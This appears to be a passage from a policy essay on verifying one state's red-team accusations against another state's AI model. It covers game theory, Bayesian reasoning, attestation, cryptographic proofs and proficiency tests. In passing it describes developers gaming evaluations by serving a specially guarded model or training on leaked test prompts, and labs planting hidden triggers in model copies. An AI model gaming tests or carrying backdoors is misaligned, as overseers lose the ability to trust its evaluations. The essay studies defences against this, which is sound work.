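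These five cases cannot show how often motivated accusers are wrong. They are well known because people argued about them, and an accusation that everybody quickly accepts leaves fewer records. Adding the American charge that Russia had broken the INF Treaty, which now looks true, would make the government accusers in the table seem more reliable. The three government cases are all American partly because the United States releases more of its documents than most countries. Similar accusations by Moscow or Beijing may have gone unexamined.

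In each government case, somebody inside the accusing government had doubts while its leaders were still making the charge. The Air Force's panel knew the yield estimates needed a correction, the State Department's analysts suspected the Niger papers were fake, and the field team in Thailand could not confirm a chemical attack. Their doubts stayed secret or reached the public in a weaker form. An outsider who saw only the final accusation would not have known that the government's own experts disagreed.

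Getting hold of the evidence often took longer than checking it. The Niger papers are the clearest example, and American officials also had the yellow spots for more than two years before anyone identified the pollen. The commercial accusations were checked faster, partly because the products were on sale. The Michigan researchers could test a defibrillator without asking Muddy Waters for one, and AMD could run the attacks on its own chips.

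The two accusers with a possible financial motive were right that the flaws existed and wrong mainly about the consequences. That doesn't mean investors are more honest than governments, because the companies they accused could sue them and test the claims within days, so inventing a flaw would have been risky. In the government cases, the accused states could deny the charge but could not inspect the American evidence until the Americans shared it.

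The targets' denials were a poor guide to the truth. Iraq denied trying to buy uranium from Niger, and inspectors found nothing to contradict it. St. Jude wrongly denied that its devices were insecure. Some rebuttals were also weaker than they looked. Disproving a screenshot did not show that the pacemakers were safe, and explaining the yellow spots did not establish how the villagers had died.

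## How much should a third party believe a rival's finding, or its silence?

Other governments may have to respond to Southland's report before a neutral laboratory has run the prompt, and some of the claims include nothing a laboratory could run. They have Southland's word, Northland's answer and whatever they know about the two states' motives. Economists and political scientists have studied how much a listener can learn from someone who wants to influence her. It depends mostly on whether she can check what he tells her.

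### Claims that nobody can check

Southland says that the relay code could black out a city, but the evidence lies in the design of its own grid, which it won't show to outsiders. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this situation, in which an informed speaker tells a listener something, the listener acts on it, and the result affects them both. It shows that the speaker in effect tells the listener only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better when the speaker's interests are closer to her own.

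Suppose the true harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The treaty body wants its estimate to match the truth, and Southland wants it to be 1 point too high. Exact figures can't work, because if the treaty body believed them, Southland would add 1 to each, the treaty body would learn to subtract 1, and Southland would start adding 2.

Southland has no reason to lie if it reports harm using two rough labels, "minor" for anything from 0 to 3 and "grave" for anything from 3 to 10. The treaty body's best estimate is 1.5 when it hears "minor" and 6.5 when it hears "grave". If the true harm is exactly 3, Southland wants the estimate to be 4, and both labels produce estimates that miss by 2.5. It therefore prefers "minor" when the harm is below 3 and "grave" when it is above 3.

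Three labels would work if Southland wanted the estimate only half a point too high, but if it wanted the estimate 2.5 or more points too high, no labels would work and the treaty body would learn nothing. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extreme case, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and uncheckable talk is no more informative than babbling. Southland and the treaty body do share an interest in avoiding a real blackout. But if Southland wants the highest possible estimate whatever the truth is, it will always say "grave", and the treaty body should ignore what it says.

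### Claims that the listener can check

Economists have usually studied either claims that prove nothing and carry no penalty for lying, or evidence that a speaker can hide but not fake. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum. Southland's prompt is close to the evidence end, and so is its record of attempts if both sides signed the log.

Suppose Southland reports its 40 successes and says, truthfully, that it made "at least 200" attempts. The treaty body knows that a signed log of the attempts exists and that Southland wants the failure to look frequent. If the total had been 200, Southland would have shown the log. If it had been 1,000, Southland would still rather show the log than let people assume 5,000. The same reasoning applies to every total except the highest one people might assume, so the treaty body can infer from a refusal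 to show the log that the total is very high, without hearing from Northland.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) shows when a listener can learn the truth from people with a stake in what she believes. If she knows which facts matter and what the speaker wants, and is shrewd enough to ask why he left something out, competition between interested parties may be unnecessary. If she is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough to bring out the truth. But she needs less knowledge and shrewdness if the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

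*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives one version of the condition, in which the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, some informed speaker wants it known. The failure rate meets this condition, because Southland will publish the evidence if the rate is high and Northland will publish its log if the rate is low. The claim that Northland planned the failure does not meet it. If Northland is guilty, Southland wants the truth known but doesn't have the training records. If Northland is innocent, it may have no record that proves it.

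Gentzkow and Kamenica also show how competition can reduce information. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of working well for a given patient. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance is above 50 per cent. If neither company tells customers whether its drug will work for them, each sells to 25 per cent of them. If both tell them, each sells to 34 per cent. But if only one tells them, it sells to 20 per cent and its competitor to 40, so neither does. If each company could also publish tests of the other's drug, it would gain by doing so, and all the information could become public. This supports letting rival states test each other's models, because states that publish tests only of their own may all prefer to publish nothing.

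The shrewd listener's reasoning fails if a speaker might have no evidence, or might have a good reason to keep it private. Southland may not want to reveal how it attacks models, and Northland may not want to reveal how it trains them. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, which Kartik co-wrote, finds that when sources lose something by disclosing evidence, they can reveal less because they expect others to reveal more. A listener can then be worse off with an additional source.

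### Opponents who can lie at a price

Most disputes between Southland and Northland would fall between these two extremes. Either side could lie, but bigger lies would be riskier. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two speakers who both know the truth and want opposite decisions. Each reports a number, and the penalty for lying grows with the number's distance from the truth. The listener then picks one of two options.

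Vaccari found that somebody lies in every equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour. In some equilibria the listener always decides correctly, but only because she holds implausible beliefs about unexpected reports. These equilibria break down if there is even a tiny chance that a report gets garbled. In the more plausible ones, both speakers tell the truth when the case is clear, because a lie big enough to win would hurt the liar more than winning would help. In close cases, both sometimes exaggerate.

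Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, use an example with two evenly matched speakers. Applied to the Northland dispute, the treaty body should condemn Northland if the true score is above 0. At a score of 0, Southland gains 1 from a condemnation and Northland loses 1. As the score rises, Southland gains more and Northland loses less. A side that lies loses the square of the lie's size. Both sides then tell the truth whenever the score is above 0.39 or below −0.39.

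Suppose the true score is 0.2, so Northland is narrowly guilty. Southland is in the right, but by Vaccari's formulas it reports the true score only 20 per cent of the time and exaggerates otherwise. Northland admits the truth about 80 per cent of the time. Southland has to exaggerate because the treaty body sides with whoever reports the number further from zero. If Southland always reported 0.2, Northland could report −0.21 and win, losing only about 0.17 by lying. The treaty body wrongly acquits Northland about 14 per cent of the time.

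An exaggerated report therefore doesn't show that the accusation is false. But when the two reports point the same way, the treaty body learns the exact truth. If Southland reports 0.5 and Northland reports 0.2, the true value is 0.2, because Northland would never make its own model look worse than it is.

Sanesi and Vaccari compare this with hearing from Southland alone. In the outcome they consider most plausible, the treaty body would then wrongly condemn Northland for every score between −0.39 and 0. Hearing from Northland as well prevents many of these mistakes and adds some wrongful acquittals, but the treaty body does better on balance. More generally, an opposing source helps if it would lose enough by lying. But a sufficiently sceptical listener can learn nearly everything from one source, and may then do better without a second. Truthful reporting is also possible with three or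 more sources if a single dissenter can't overturn the rest, although Sanesi and Vaccari don't show that the sources would behave that way.

The economist Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that a listener always does better with opposed speakers than with one neutral investigator if the speakers cannot lie. Vaccari found that when the speakers can lie, the listener does better with the investigator, provided the investigator has good enough information. A neutral laboratory that can run Southland's prompt is such an investigator.

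Real people don't follow these models exactly. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson had people play a game in which several speakers made claims that listeners couldn't check. In theory, listeners could usually have learned everything, but they normally learned only part of it, because speakers exaggerated and listeners used various rules of thumb to interpret them.

### When a source speaks against its own side

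Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out sources that share her leanings. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains why this can be useful in foreign policy. If an adviser who nearly always favours a plan advises against it, the leader learns that something is badly wrong with it, which is a clearer warning than a neutral adviser could give.

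*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) applies similar reasoning to mediators. In 1982 Alexander Haig, who had made the yellow rain accusation the year before, tried to persuade Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathised with Britain but tried to act as a neutral. When he sent an envoy with a final warning, General Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," but they did. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milosevic of Serbia to accept a deal over Kosovo, after Russian officials had warned Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously.

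Kydd argues that Milosevic could believe Russia because it was on Serbia's side. If NATO had been bluffing, Russia would have wanted Milosevic to hold out. Haig would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not Britain was bluffing, so Argentina had little reason to believe his warning. These are only two cases, and they differed in other ways. For example, NATO had been bombing Serbia for months by the time Milosevic gave in.

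In Kydd's model, a neutral mediator who cares only about preventing war will tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not it is true, so neither side should believe the mediator. The treaty's secretariat might similarly want to keep the treaty alive above all. If it told Southland that the relay failure was minor, Southland could reasonably suspect that it would have said so even if the failure were serious. A friend of Southland would be more convincing. The secretariat does have some reason to be truthful, since it will need both sides to believe it in the next dispute.

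A third party can't tell whether a source is speaking against its interest without knowing what that interest is. Southland might announce that Northland's model is safe in order to help hide a flaw that Southland's spies are using, even though the announcement would look like an admission against its interest.

### Working out how much to believe

An example with invented numbers shows how much a rival's report should change a third party's mind. Suppose that one in five AI models like Northland's has a failure that would disqualify it under the treaty. If Northland's model has such a failure, Southland reports it 90 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, Southland still reports one half the time, through exaggeration, fabrication or honest error.

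Now imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 200 with a real failure, Southland reports 180. Of the 800 without one, it reports 400. Only 180 of its 580 reports are right, so after hearing one, a third party should put the chance of a real failure at

180 / (180 + 400) = 31 per cent

The report raised the chance that the failure is real from 20 to 31 per cent, a small change for such an alarming accusation. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the failure is real than if it is not. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

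A neutral laboratory then repeats the test. It confirms 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false ones. Of the 180 correct reports it confirms 162, and of the 400 incorrect ones it confirms 20, so the chance rises to

162 / (162 + 20) = 89 per cent

The laboratory's likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, ten times Southland's. If the laboratory fails to confirm the report, the chance that the failure is real falls to under 5 per cent, because 18 of the 398 unconfirmed reports describe real failures.

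These sums assume that the laboratory's mistakes are independent of Southland's, so it wrongly confirms 5 per cent of Southland's false reports. Suppose instead that half of Southland's false reports come from an automatic scorer that flags harmless answers, and the laboratory uses the same scorer. It would then confirm all 200 of those reports and 10 of the other 200, and the chance that a confirmed report is true would rise only to 162 / (162 + 210), or 44 per cent. French support for the American claim about uranium from Niger was not independent either, because both relied on the same forged papers.

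### What silence is worth

If Southland, an eager accuser, tests the model and reports nothing, its silence is also evidence, and on these numbers it is quite reassuring. Southland stays silent on 20 of the 200 real failures and 400 of the 800 sound models, so its silence lowers the chance of a real failure from 20 per cent to 20 / 420, or about 5 per cent.

Southland's silence is much less reassuring if its spies sometimes want to keep a flaw for themselves. Suppose they keep 40 per cent of its real finds secret. Southland finds 180 real failures, hides 72 and reports 108. It also missed 20, so it is silent about 92 real failures in all. The chance of a real failure when Southland is silent is then 92 / 492, or about 19 per cent, so other governments learn almost nothing from its silence.

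Secrecy also weakens Southland's accusations. It now reports 108 real failures and 400 false ones, so a report raises the chance of a real failure only from 20 per cent to 21. If Southland kept more than about 44 per cent of its real finds secret and still made as many false reports, an accusation would slightly lower that chance and silence would raise it.

The table shows how these figures vary by type of tester. Northland's ally rarely criticises Northland, but its criticisms are nearly always right.

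| Tester | Reports a real failure | Reports a false one | Chance after a report | After silence | After a report that the laboratory confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and open | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% | 98% |
| Eager to accuse | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% | 89% |
| Eager, but keeps 40% of real finds secret | 54% | 50% | 21% | 19% | 83% |
| Accuses just as often either way | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% | 82% |
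| Northland's ally | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% | 99% |

An accusation from Northland's ally is about as strong evidence as Southland's accusation combined with a laboratory's confirmation. The last column varies much less than the fourth because the tester's motives make little difference once a good laboratory has confirmed a failure.

The figures treat all failures as equally likely to stay secret. This probably makes the rival look more open than it is, since its spies would rather keep the worst ones secret. Other governments might learn more from what Southland does than from what it publishes. If Southland says nothing about Northland's model but quietly replaces the relays in its own substations, it has probably found a failure.

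### What the host's denial is worth

Northland will almost certainly deny the report, because admitting the failure could drive away its company's customers and might mean admitting a breach. If it denies every false report and 95 per cent of true ones, its denial would lower the chance that the report is true from 31 per cent to 30. An admission would confirm the report, as Anthropic's did over Claude Code's hidden marker.

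Northland knows things that nobody else does, such as what its own tests found before release. Its denial is much more credible if it comes with those results, its training records or the log of Southland's tests, and others can check them.

If Northland refuses to open its records, a third party should be suspicious, but not certain that it is guilty. Suppose an innocent host refuses 30 per cent of the time and a guilty one 90 per cent. A refusal would then raise the chance that Northland is guilty from 31 per cent to 57 per cent. An innocent host might refuse because its records contain trade secrets or would help a rival attack the model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes this problem in the monitoring of AI computing, where the access that would reassure a rival can also reveal secrets. A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt if innocent hosts often refuse too.

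### "The tester is biased"

Northland can also reply that Southland is a rival and nobody should listen to it. Any third party already knows that Southland is a rival, and the assumption that it makes false reports half the time already allows for its bias. That is why its report raises the chance only to 31 per cent, when a careful tester's would raise it to 69. A third party that marked the report down again would be counting the bias twice. Even a report from a tester who accuses just as often whatever the truth is would leave the chance at 20 per cent, where it started, so it wouldn't be evidence that the model is safe.

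People can also find a bias in almost anyone. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) uses its own author as an example. Critics could accuse him of conservative bias because he is a well-off white man, or of liberal bias because he is a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Northland is at least as biased about its own model as Southland is, so anyone who dismisses Southland's finding because of bias would have to dismiss Northland's denial too.

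Southland's motives matter most where its word is the only evidence, as with the damage to its grid. They hardly matter for a prompt that others can run. St. Jude's accusers had a financial motive, but its devices did have serious flaws.

### How much doubt to accept

Third parties have their own loyalties. A country that buys its AI from Northland, or relies on its army for protection, may start by putting the chance of a serious failure at only 5 per cent. One of Southland's allies may start at 50 per cent. After the same report, the first should move to 9 per cent and the second to 64. After the laboratory confirms it, they should be at 63 and 97. They can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, although by less than at the start. In practice they would probably also disagree about how often Southland lies and whether the laboratory is neutral.

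Governments that agree on the chance that a failure is real may still disagree about whether to condemn Northland. Let F be the harm of condemning Northland when the failure isn't real, and M the harm of doing nothing when it is. A government should condemn Northland if the chance of a real failure is above F / (F + M). A country whose grid is exposed might think that ignoring a real failure would be four times as harmful as a wrongful condemnation, and would then act at anything above 20 per cent. A country that depends on the treaty might think the reverse, and would act only above 80 per cent. At 31 per cent only the first country would act, and neither would be making a mistake, while at 89 per cent both would act.

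No laboratory can choose F and M for them. Daley makes this point with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could say how well instruments distinguished a bomb from an earthquake, but each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

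Daley adds that politicians can use real doubt for their own purposes. A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, although nobody was sure how practical this was. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed it would be easy and argued that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Supporters pointed out how hard it would be and how much a country would lose if caught. Northland's friends could likewise demand more certainty each time new evidence arrived.

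Sometimes a third party can meet that demand. If a second laboratory, equally good and independent of the first, also confirmed the failure, the chance that the failure is real would rise from 89 per cent to over 99. But no number of laboratories can show that Northland planned the failure, so a government that refuses to act until it is certain of that will probably never act.

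## Which testing rules would expose an inflated or invented finding?

A good neutral laboratory can raise the chance that Southland's report is true from 31 per cent to 89, but only if it gets the right model, the full prompt and an honest count of attempts. A treaty could oblige both sides to supply them. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues for setting up such verification measures before the two sides trust each other. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections rather than trust. For AI she wants tamper-evident records and tests that third parties can repeat, so that deception becomes "harder and more costly". She is mainly thinking of developers who say their models are safe, but the same measures would hinder a tester who lied about a failure.

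### Proving which model Southland tested

Northland can fix the model's identity with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the string or to build a second file with the same string, so Northland can publish the hash of its weights before the test without revealing them. It should also publish hashes of the filter, the settings and any standing instructions, since changing those changes what the model does.

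Suppose Southland then retrains a copy of the weights and reports the copy's failures as failures of Northland's model. A laboratory that calculates the fingerprint of Southland's copy will get a string that doesn't match the published one. Northland also can't quietly repair the model after the accusation and hand the laboratory the repaired version, because that fingerprint wouldn't match either. Calculating the fingerprint takes very little compute, but Northland has to keep the tested version and let the laboratory load it. Northland could still cheat by publishing the fingerprint of a specially guarded model and selling customers a less guarded one, because customers who see only answers can't calculate a fingerprint.

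A signed log protects the record of what the testers did. Each side holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the secret key can sign a text, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the text has changed. After each exchange, the test computer records the prompt, the answer, the settings and the fingerprint of the previous entry, and adds both sides' signatures. If either side later removes or inserts a conversation, the fingerprints or signatures will no longer match.

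Northland's own log would already expose an invented conversation, a missing instruction or a false count of attempts, but other governments might suspect Northland of editing it. With both signatures on every entry, they don't have to take Northland's word, and Northland can't claim that a real conversation never happened.

Southland could get round the log by making its 5,000 failed attempts on the version that Northland sells to the public, through ordinary customer accounts, and then typing only the wording that worked into the signed session. Northland could refuse to sign an embarrassing entry, so the computer should sign for both sides before anyone reads the answer. Northland would also see a month of Southland's attack methods in the log, and could use them to strengthen its own model or to attack Southland's.

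### Hardware that signs for what it ran

Northland could hide its weights and Southland its prompts if both sent them to a machine that neither could look inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. It relies on an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements that outsiders can trace back to it. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it, producing an attestation. Each side sends in its secrets only if the fingerprint matches that of the software it agreed to.

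Trask's team loaded Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave along with prompts from AILuminate, a private safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before. The design kept the prompts from Google and the weights from the outside testers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts. In an earlier trial in 2024, the British institute and Anthropic used only GPT-2, a small and very old model, and five rows of test data.

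Secret prompts stop Northland from training its model to pass the test. This is a real risk. Trask and colleagues cite researchers who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined. But if Northland never sees the prompts, it can't respond to Southland's accusation by searching its own log for an instruction that Southland left out.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a record that would help expose inflated or invented findings. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and its data. A secure enclave then runs the test and signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model, the program, the data and the result, which goes into a public log. If Southland accused Northland, it would have to show its prompts to a neutral laboratory, which could check them against the published fingerprint.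 Customers could also check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested, so Northland could no longer pass the test with a specially guarded model and give customers a different one.

The cost depends on the chip. Schnabl's team ran a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave without a graphics chip and paid $5.80 for every 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The enclave was also about 110 times slower. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves. The Google pilot used one, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5 per cent. They say the main costs are now legal agreements and code review.

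The pilot also required a lot of trust in Google, which supplied both the model and the cloud computers. Google's engineers couldn't strip all the proprietary code out of Gemini in time, so the testers accepted that they could not inspect everything that ran. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. Partners can tolerate that, but Southland would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement from Northland.

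Even a perfect attestation only identifies the software, and doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide to the chipmaker AMD's enclaves, that a program with a backdoor would still get a valid attestation. Users also have to trust AMD and whoever physically holds the machine. Researchers have broken such protections by tampering with a computer's memory, and have extracted the root secret from first-generation chips, which let them forge attestations.

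These weaknesses may be tolerable between companies, but if the machine stood in Northland, a government laboratory with specialists and years to spare could attack it. Beijing would also have to trust AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which are American companies that answer to Washington. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that secure outside testing is nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but that existing hardware may not be secure enough between states. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware. Forging a result would then require breaking every maker's chips, but stealing the weights would require breaking only one maker's.

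### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof is another way to show what a model did without revealing its weights. Northland's computer produces a short piece of data that it could produce only if a model with the published fingerprint had given a certain answer. Southland checks the proof and learns nothing else about the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies this to test scores, and has users check the fingerprint again whenever they use the model, so that the developer can't swap in a different one.

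Such proofs used to be far too slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a small Llama model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). A newer system, described in *Sable* (2026), needs 40 to 64 times less computing time per weight and token, partly because it ran on a better graphics chip. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token answer from a model with 32 billion weights would take about 15 to 25 seconds, compared with about 16 minutes at zkLLM's rate. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but its developers report that another recent system, FlashProve, does so with similar computing time on short texts.

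Another approach needs less computation because it checks only part of the calculation. Northland's computer commits to all its intermediate results, which takes a few thousandths of a second, and then reveals the ones the checker requests. The proof is larger, about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some weights, which Northland might not allow.

Any of these proofs would expose a tester who swapped the model or invented an answer, but none would show whether the code switches off a relay.

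### Replication when the answers vary

Running a prompt again rarely gives exactly the same answer, even when nobody has cheated. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with the randomness of its word choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how busy the machine is. Even a tiny difference can change one word, and then the rest of the answer.

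Engineers can remove this variation by making every machine calculate in exactly the same way. A dispute would then be easy to settle, because any honest rerun would match to the last digit. *EigenAI* (2026) depends on this exact match, and a single digit of drift would undermine it. The method slows the model down, since graphics chips are fast partly because they do many additions at once in no fixed order. *LLM-42* (2026) tries to avoid most of that slowdown by running the model at full speed, checking the result afterwards and going back wherever it finds a mismatch.

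Karvonen's team instead measures how far an answer strays from what the model should have given. For each possible next token, a model calculates a score. The computer adds a random number to every score and picks the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T × g

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the random number affects the choice of token. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that produces the same sequence each time it is used.

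Suppose T is 1, and the model gives "open" a score of 2.0 and "trip" a score of 1.5. The random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, so the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and the computer picks "trip". A laboratory with the same weights, prompt and seed will get nearly the same totals. If Southland's transcript has "open" at that point, its total is 0.3 lower than that of "trip". One small gap could be a rounding error, but many gaps, or large ones, show that the transcript did not come from that model with that seed.

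In the team's experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The team set the limit for acceptable differences in advance, using runs on trusted machines. With 300 tokens, the method almost always distinguished the original model from a copy compressed to save memory, so it would catch a host that quietly served a cheaper version during the test. It was less reliable at detecting small changes when the two sides used different types of graphics chip.

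Recording the seed helps most with rare failures. A laboratory needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to cast serious doubt on a claimed rate of one in 1,000. But if Southland recorded the seed, the laboratory can check the one bad answer in a single pass, provided it has the weights or access to an enclave that holds them.

Southland could still try thousands of seeds and report the one that failed. To prevent this, each side could pick a random number and publish its fingerprint. Both would then reveal their numbers and add them to make the seed, so neither could control it. The transcript would prove that the failure happened, and the laboratory would use fresh seeds to measure how often it happens.

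The two sides should also agree on what counts as confirming a rate. Suppose Southland claims that a prompt causes a failure one time in five. The laboratory runs the prompt 100 times and confirms the claim if it sees at least 12 failures. If the true rate is one in five, this rule wrongly rejects the claim about 1 per cent of the time. If the true rate is one in 20, the rule wrongly accepts it less than half a per cent of the time. Agreeing on the rule prevents Northland from citing ten clean reruns as a rebuttal and Southland from dismissing 100 runs as too few.

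Checking a random sample of results is often enough to catch forgery, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests for tests that developers run on their own models. If Southland forged 10 of its 40 successes, a laboratory that checked 10 of the 40 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one forgery.

### Testing the testers

Governments already test laboratories in this way. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. It sends suspicious samples to laboratories in member states, and every laboratory on its list must regularly pass a test in which it identifies chemicals that another laboratory has added to soil or water.

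Under OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a laboratory gains a point for each chemical it identifies correctly and loses one for each it misses. It fails if it reports even one false positive, meaning a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there. Each identification should rest on at least two analysis techniques, with the data attached, and the report is due within 15 days. OPCW (2022) describes a round in which three laboratories failed because of false positives. A false positive still earned an F in OPCW (2025).

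Laboratories from hostile states accept this. In the round that ended in March 2026, laboratories had to find seven chemicals (OPCW, 2026). One American laboratory, two Chinese, two Russian and one Iranian got the top mark. Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals correctly but got a D because it had not supplied enough data to support any of them.

For AI, a neutral laboratory could train a hidden trigger into ten copies of a model, leave ten other copies unchanged, and give Southland's experts all 20 without labels. The experts would have to identify the ten with the trigger. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten copies out of 20, so experts who guessed would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of getting all 20 right and about a 1 in 1,800 chance of getting at least 18 right. Experiments with poisoned training data have shown that planting a trigger is practical.

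Including unflawed copies would catch testers who report failures everywhere, whether through bias, a generous scorer or orders from a ministry. It would also let third parties measure the false-alarm rate, which they now have to guess. The calculation for Southland assumed that it reports a failure half the time when there isn't one. Ten unflawed copies are too few for a precise estimate, because testers who wrongly report a failure in one sound model in four still have a 6 per cent chance of reporting no failures in all ten.

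A "clean" copy is one in which the laboratory planted nothing, but it may still have real flaws that its makers never noticed. If the examiners treated the discovery of such a flaw as a false positive, they would punish the tester for being right. The OPCW has a similar problem with chemicals that form in a sample by themselves, and doesn't count reports of them as false. An AI examiner could rerun the tester's prompt on the clean copy and fail the tester only if the prompt didn't work. The examiner could also ask a narrower question, such as which copies respond to a secret phrase. A flaw in the original model would probably appear in all 20 copies, so it wouldn't help anyone tell the copies apart.

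Southland could do honest work in the exam and then cheat on the real test. The OPCW makes that harder by having real samples arrive in three unlabelled containers, one holding the sample, one a control and one a blank, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. A treaty body could also include copies of Northland's model in the real inspection, some with planted flaws and some without. Northland would have to let a neutral laboratory alter its weights, which is a lot to ask, and Southland might recognise the real model by comparing its answers with the public version's.

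Planted flaws could also discourage Southland's experts from hiding what they find. If they find a dangerous flaw in one of the copies, they can't be sure whether it is a real one their spies would like to keep or a planted one, so they risk failing the test if they don't report it. But Southland might still hide a flaw so valuable that nobody would have planted it. Neither side should choose the planted flaws, because Northland could press the laboratory to pick ones nobody could find, to make Southland's experts look incompetent.

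### Agreeing on the terms first

Southland reported an 87 per cent failure rate for a model that gave customers the dangerous code one time in 1,000. Each step it took to reach that figure was defensible, but the two sides could have agreed beforehand whether the filter is on, how many attempts count as one test, what the model must produce for an attempt to count as a failure, and who reads the answers that a scorer flags. Such rules take little effort and mostly catch exaggeration. But if they also fix the prompts, Northland can train its model to refuse exactly those, and Southland's experts lose the freedom to improvise that made them worth inviting.

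Southland could keep its prompts secret and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them before the test. That would stop Northland from preparing for the prompts and Southland from replacing them after seeing which ones worked. For attacks that Southland's experts improvise during the test, the agreement could fix only how they are counted and scored. Both states would still try to get terms that favor them. Northland might argue for a threshold that its model is sure to pass, and Southland for one that no model could pass.

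Running the same test on Southland's own model would discourage exaggeration. If the scorer counted failures too readily, or read the treaty so strictly that every capable model breached it, the results would count against Southland too. The test would also show whether the failure is peculiar to Northland's model. The joint nuclear experiment of 1988 allowed a similar comparison by giving Washington a Soviet explosion of known size to compare with its own.

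This would expose failures in Southland's own model, and Southland might give up testing to avoid that. Southland knows its own prompts, so it could also cheat by training its model to refuse them before the test. To prevent this, the laboratory should write new wordings after both sides have published their fingerprints. Southland could also pick a subject on which its own model happens to be well guarded. Including a few models from other countries would make that easier to notice, but would require more tests.

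### Reporting to the host first

A reporting rule would require Southland to send its finding to Northland and a neutral laboratory, then wait a fixed time before publishing. Northland could point out mistakes while they are still easy to correct, and fix a real flaw before criminals hear of it. Southland could no longer benefit from a story that spreads for weeks before anyone can check it.

States have something similar for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* asks a state with doubts about another to try to clear them up with that state first, whenever possible. The other state must answer within ten days with enough information to resolve the matter. A state can also send its question through the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member governments, which must forward it within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can call in experts. France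 used this route in a joint request in March 2026 and was still corresponding with the Council in May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). These requests aren't secret, because the Council tells all the members about them.

An AI treaty might give Northland ten days to answer and 90 days to repair the model, as is common with software flaws, before Southland publishes the full prompt. The deadline would keep Northland from stalling forever, but Northland could still repair the model in that time and then deny that anything was wrong, which is why it should have published the fingerprint beforehand. Southland could break the rule by leaking the story to a friendly newspaper, and it would be hard to prove who did it. A state looking for an excuse to leave the treaty would have little reason to wait for the deadline.

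### Penalties for abusive accusations

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, in which OPCW inspectors visit any site in another member state. The requesting state must give the information behind its concern and must avoid unfounded requests. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice.

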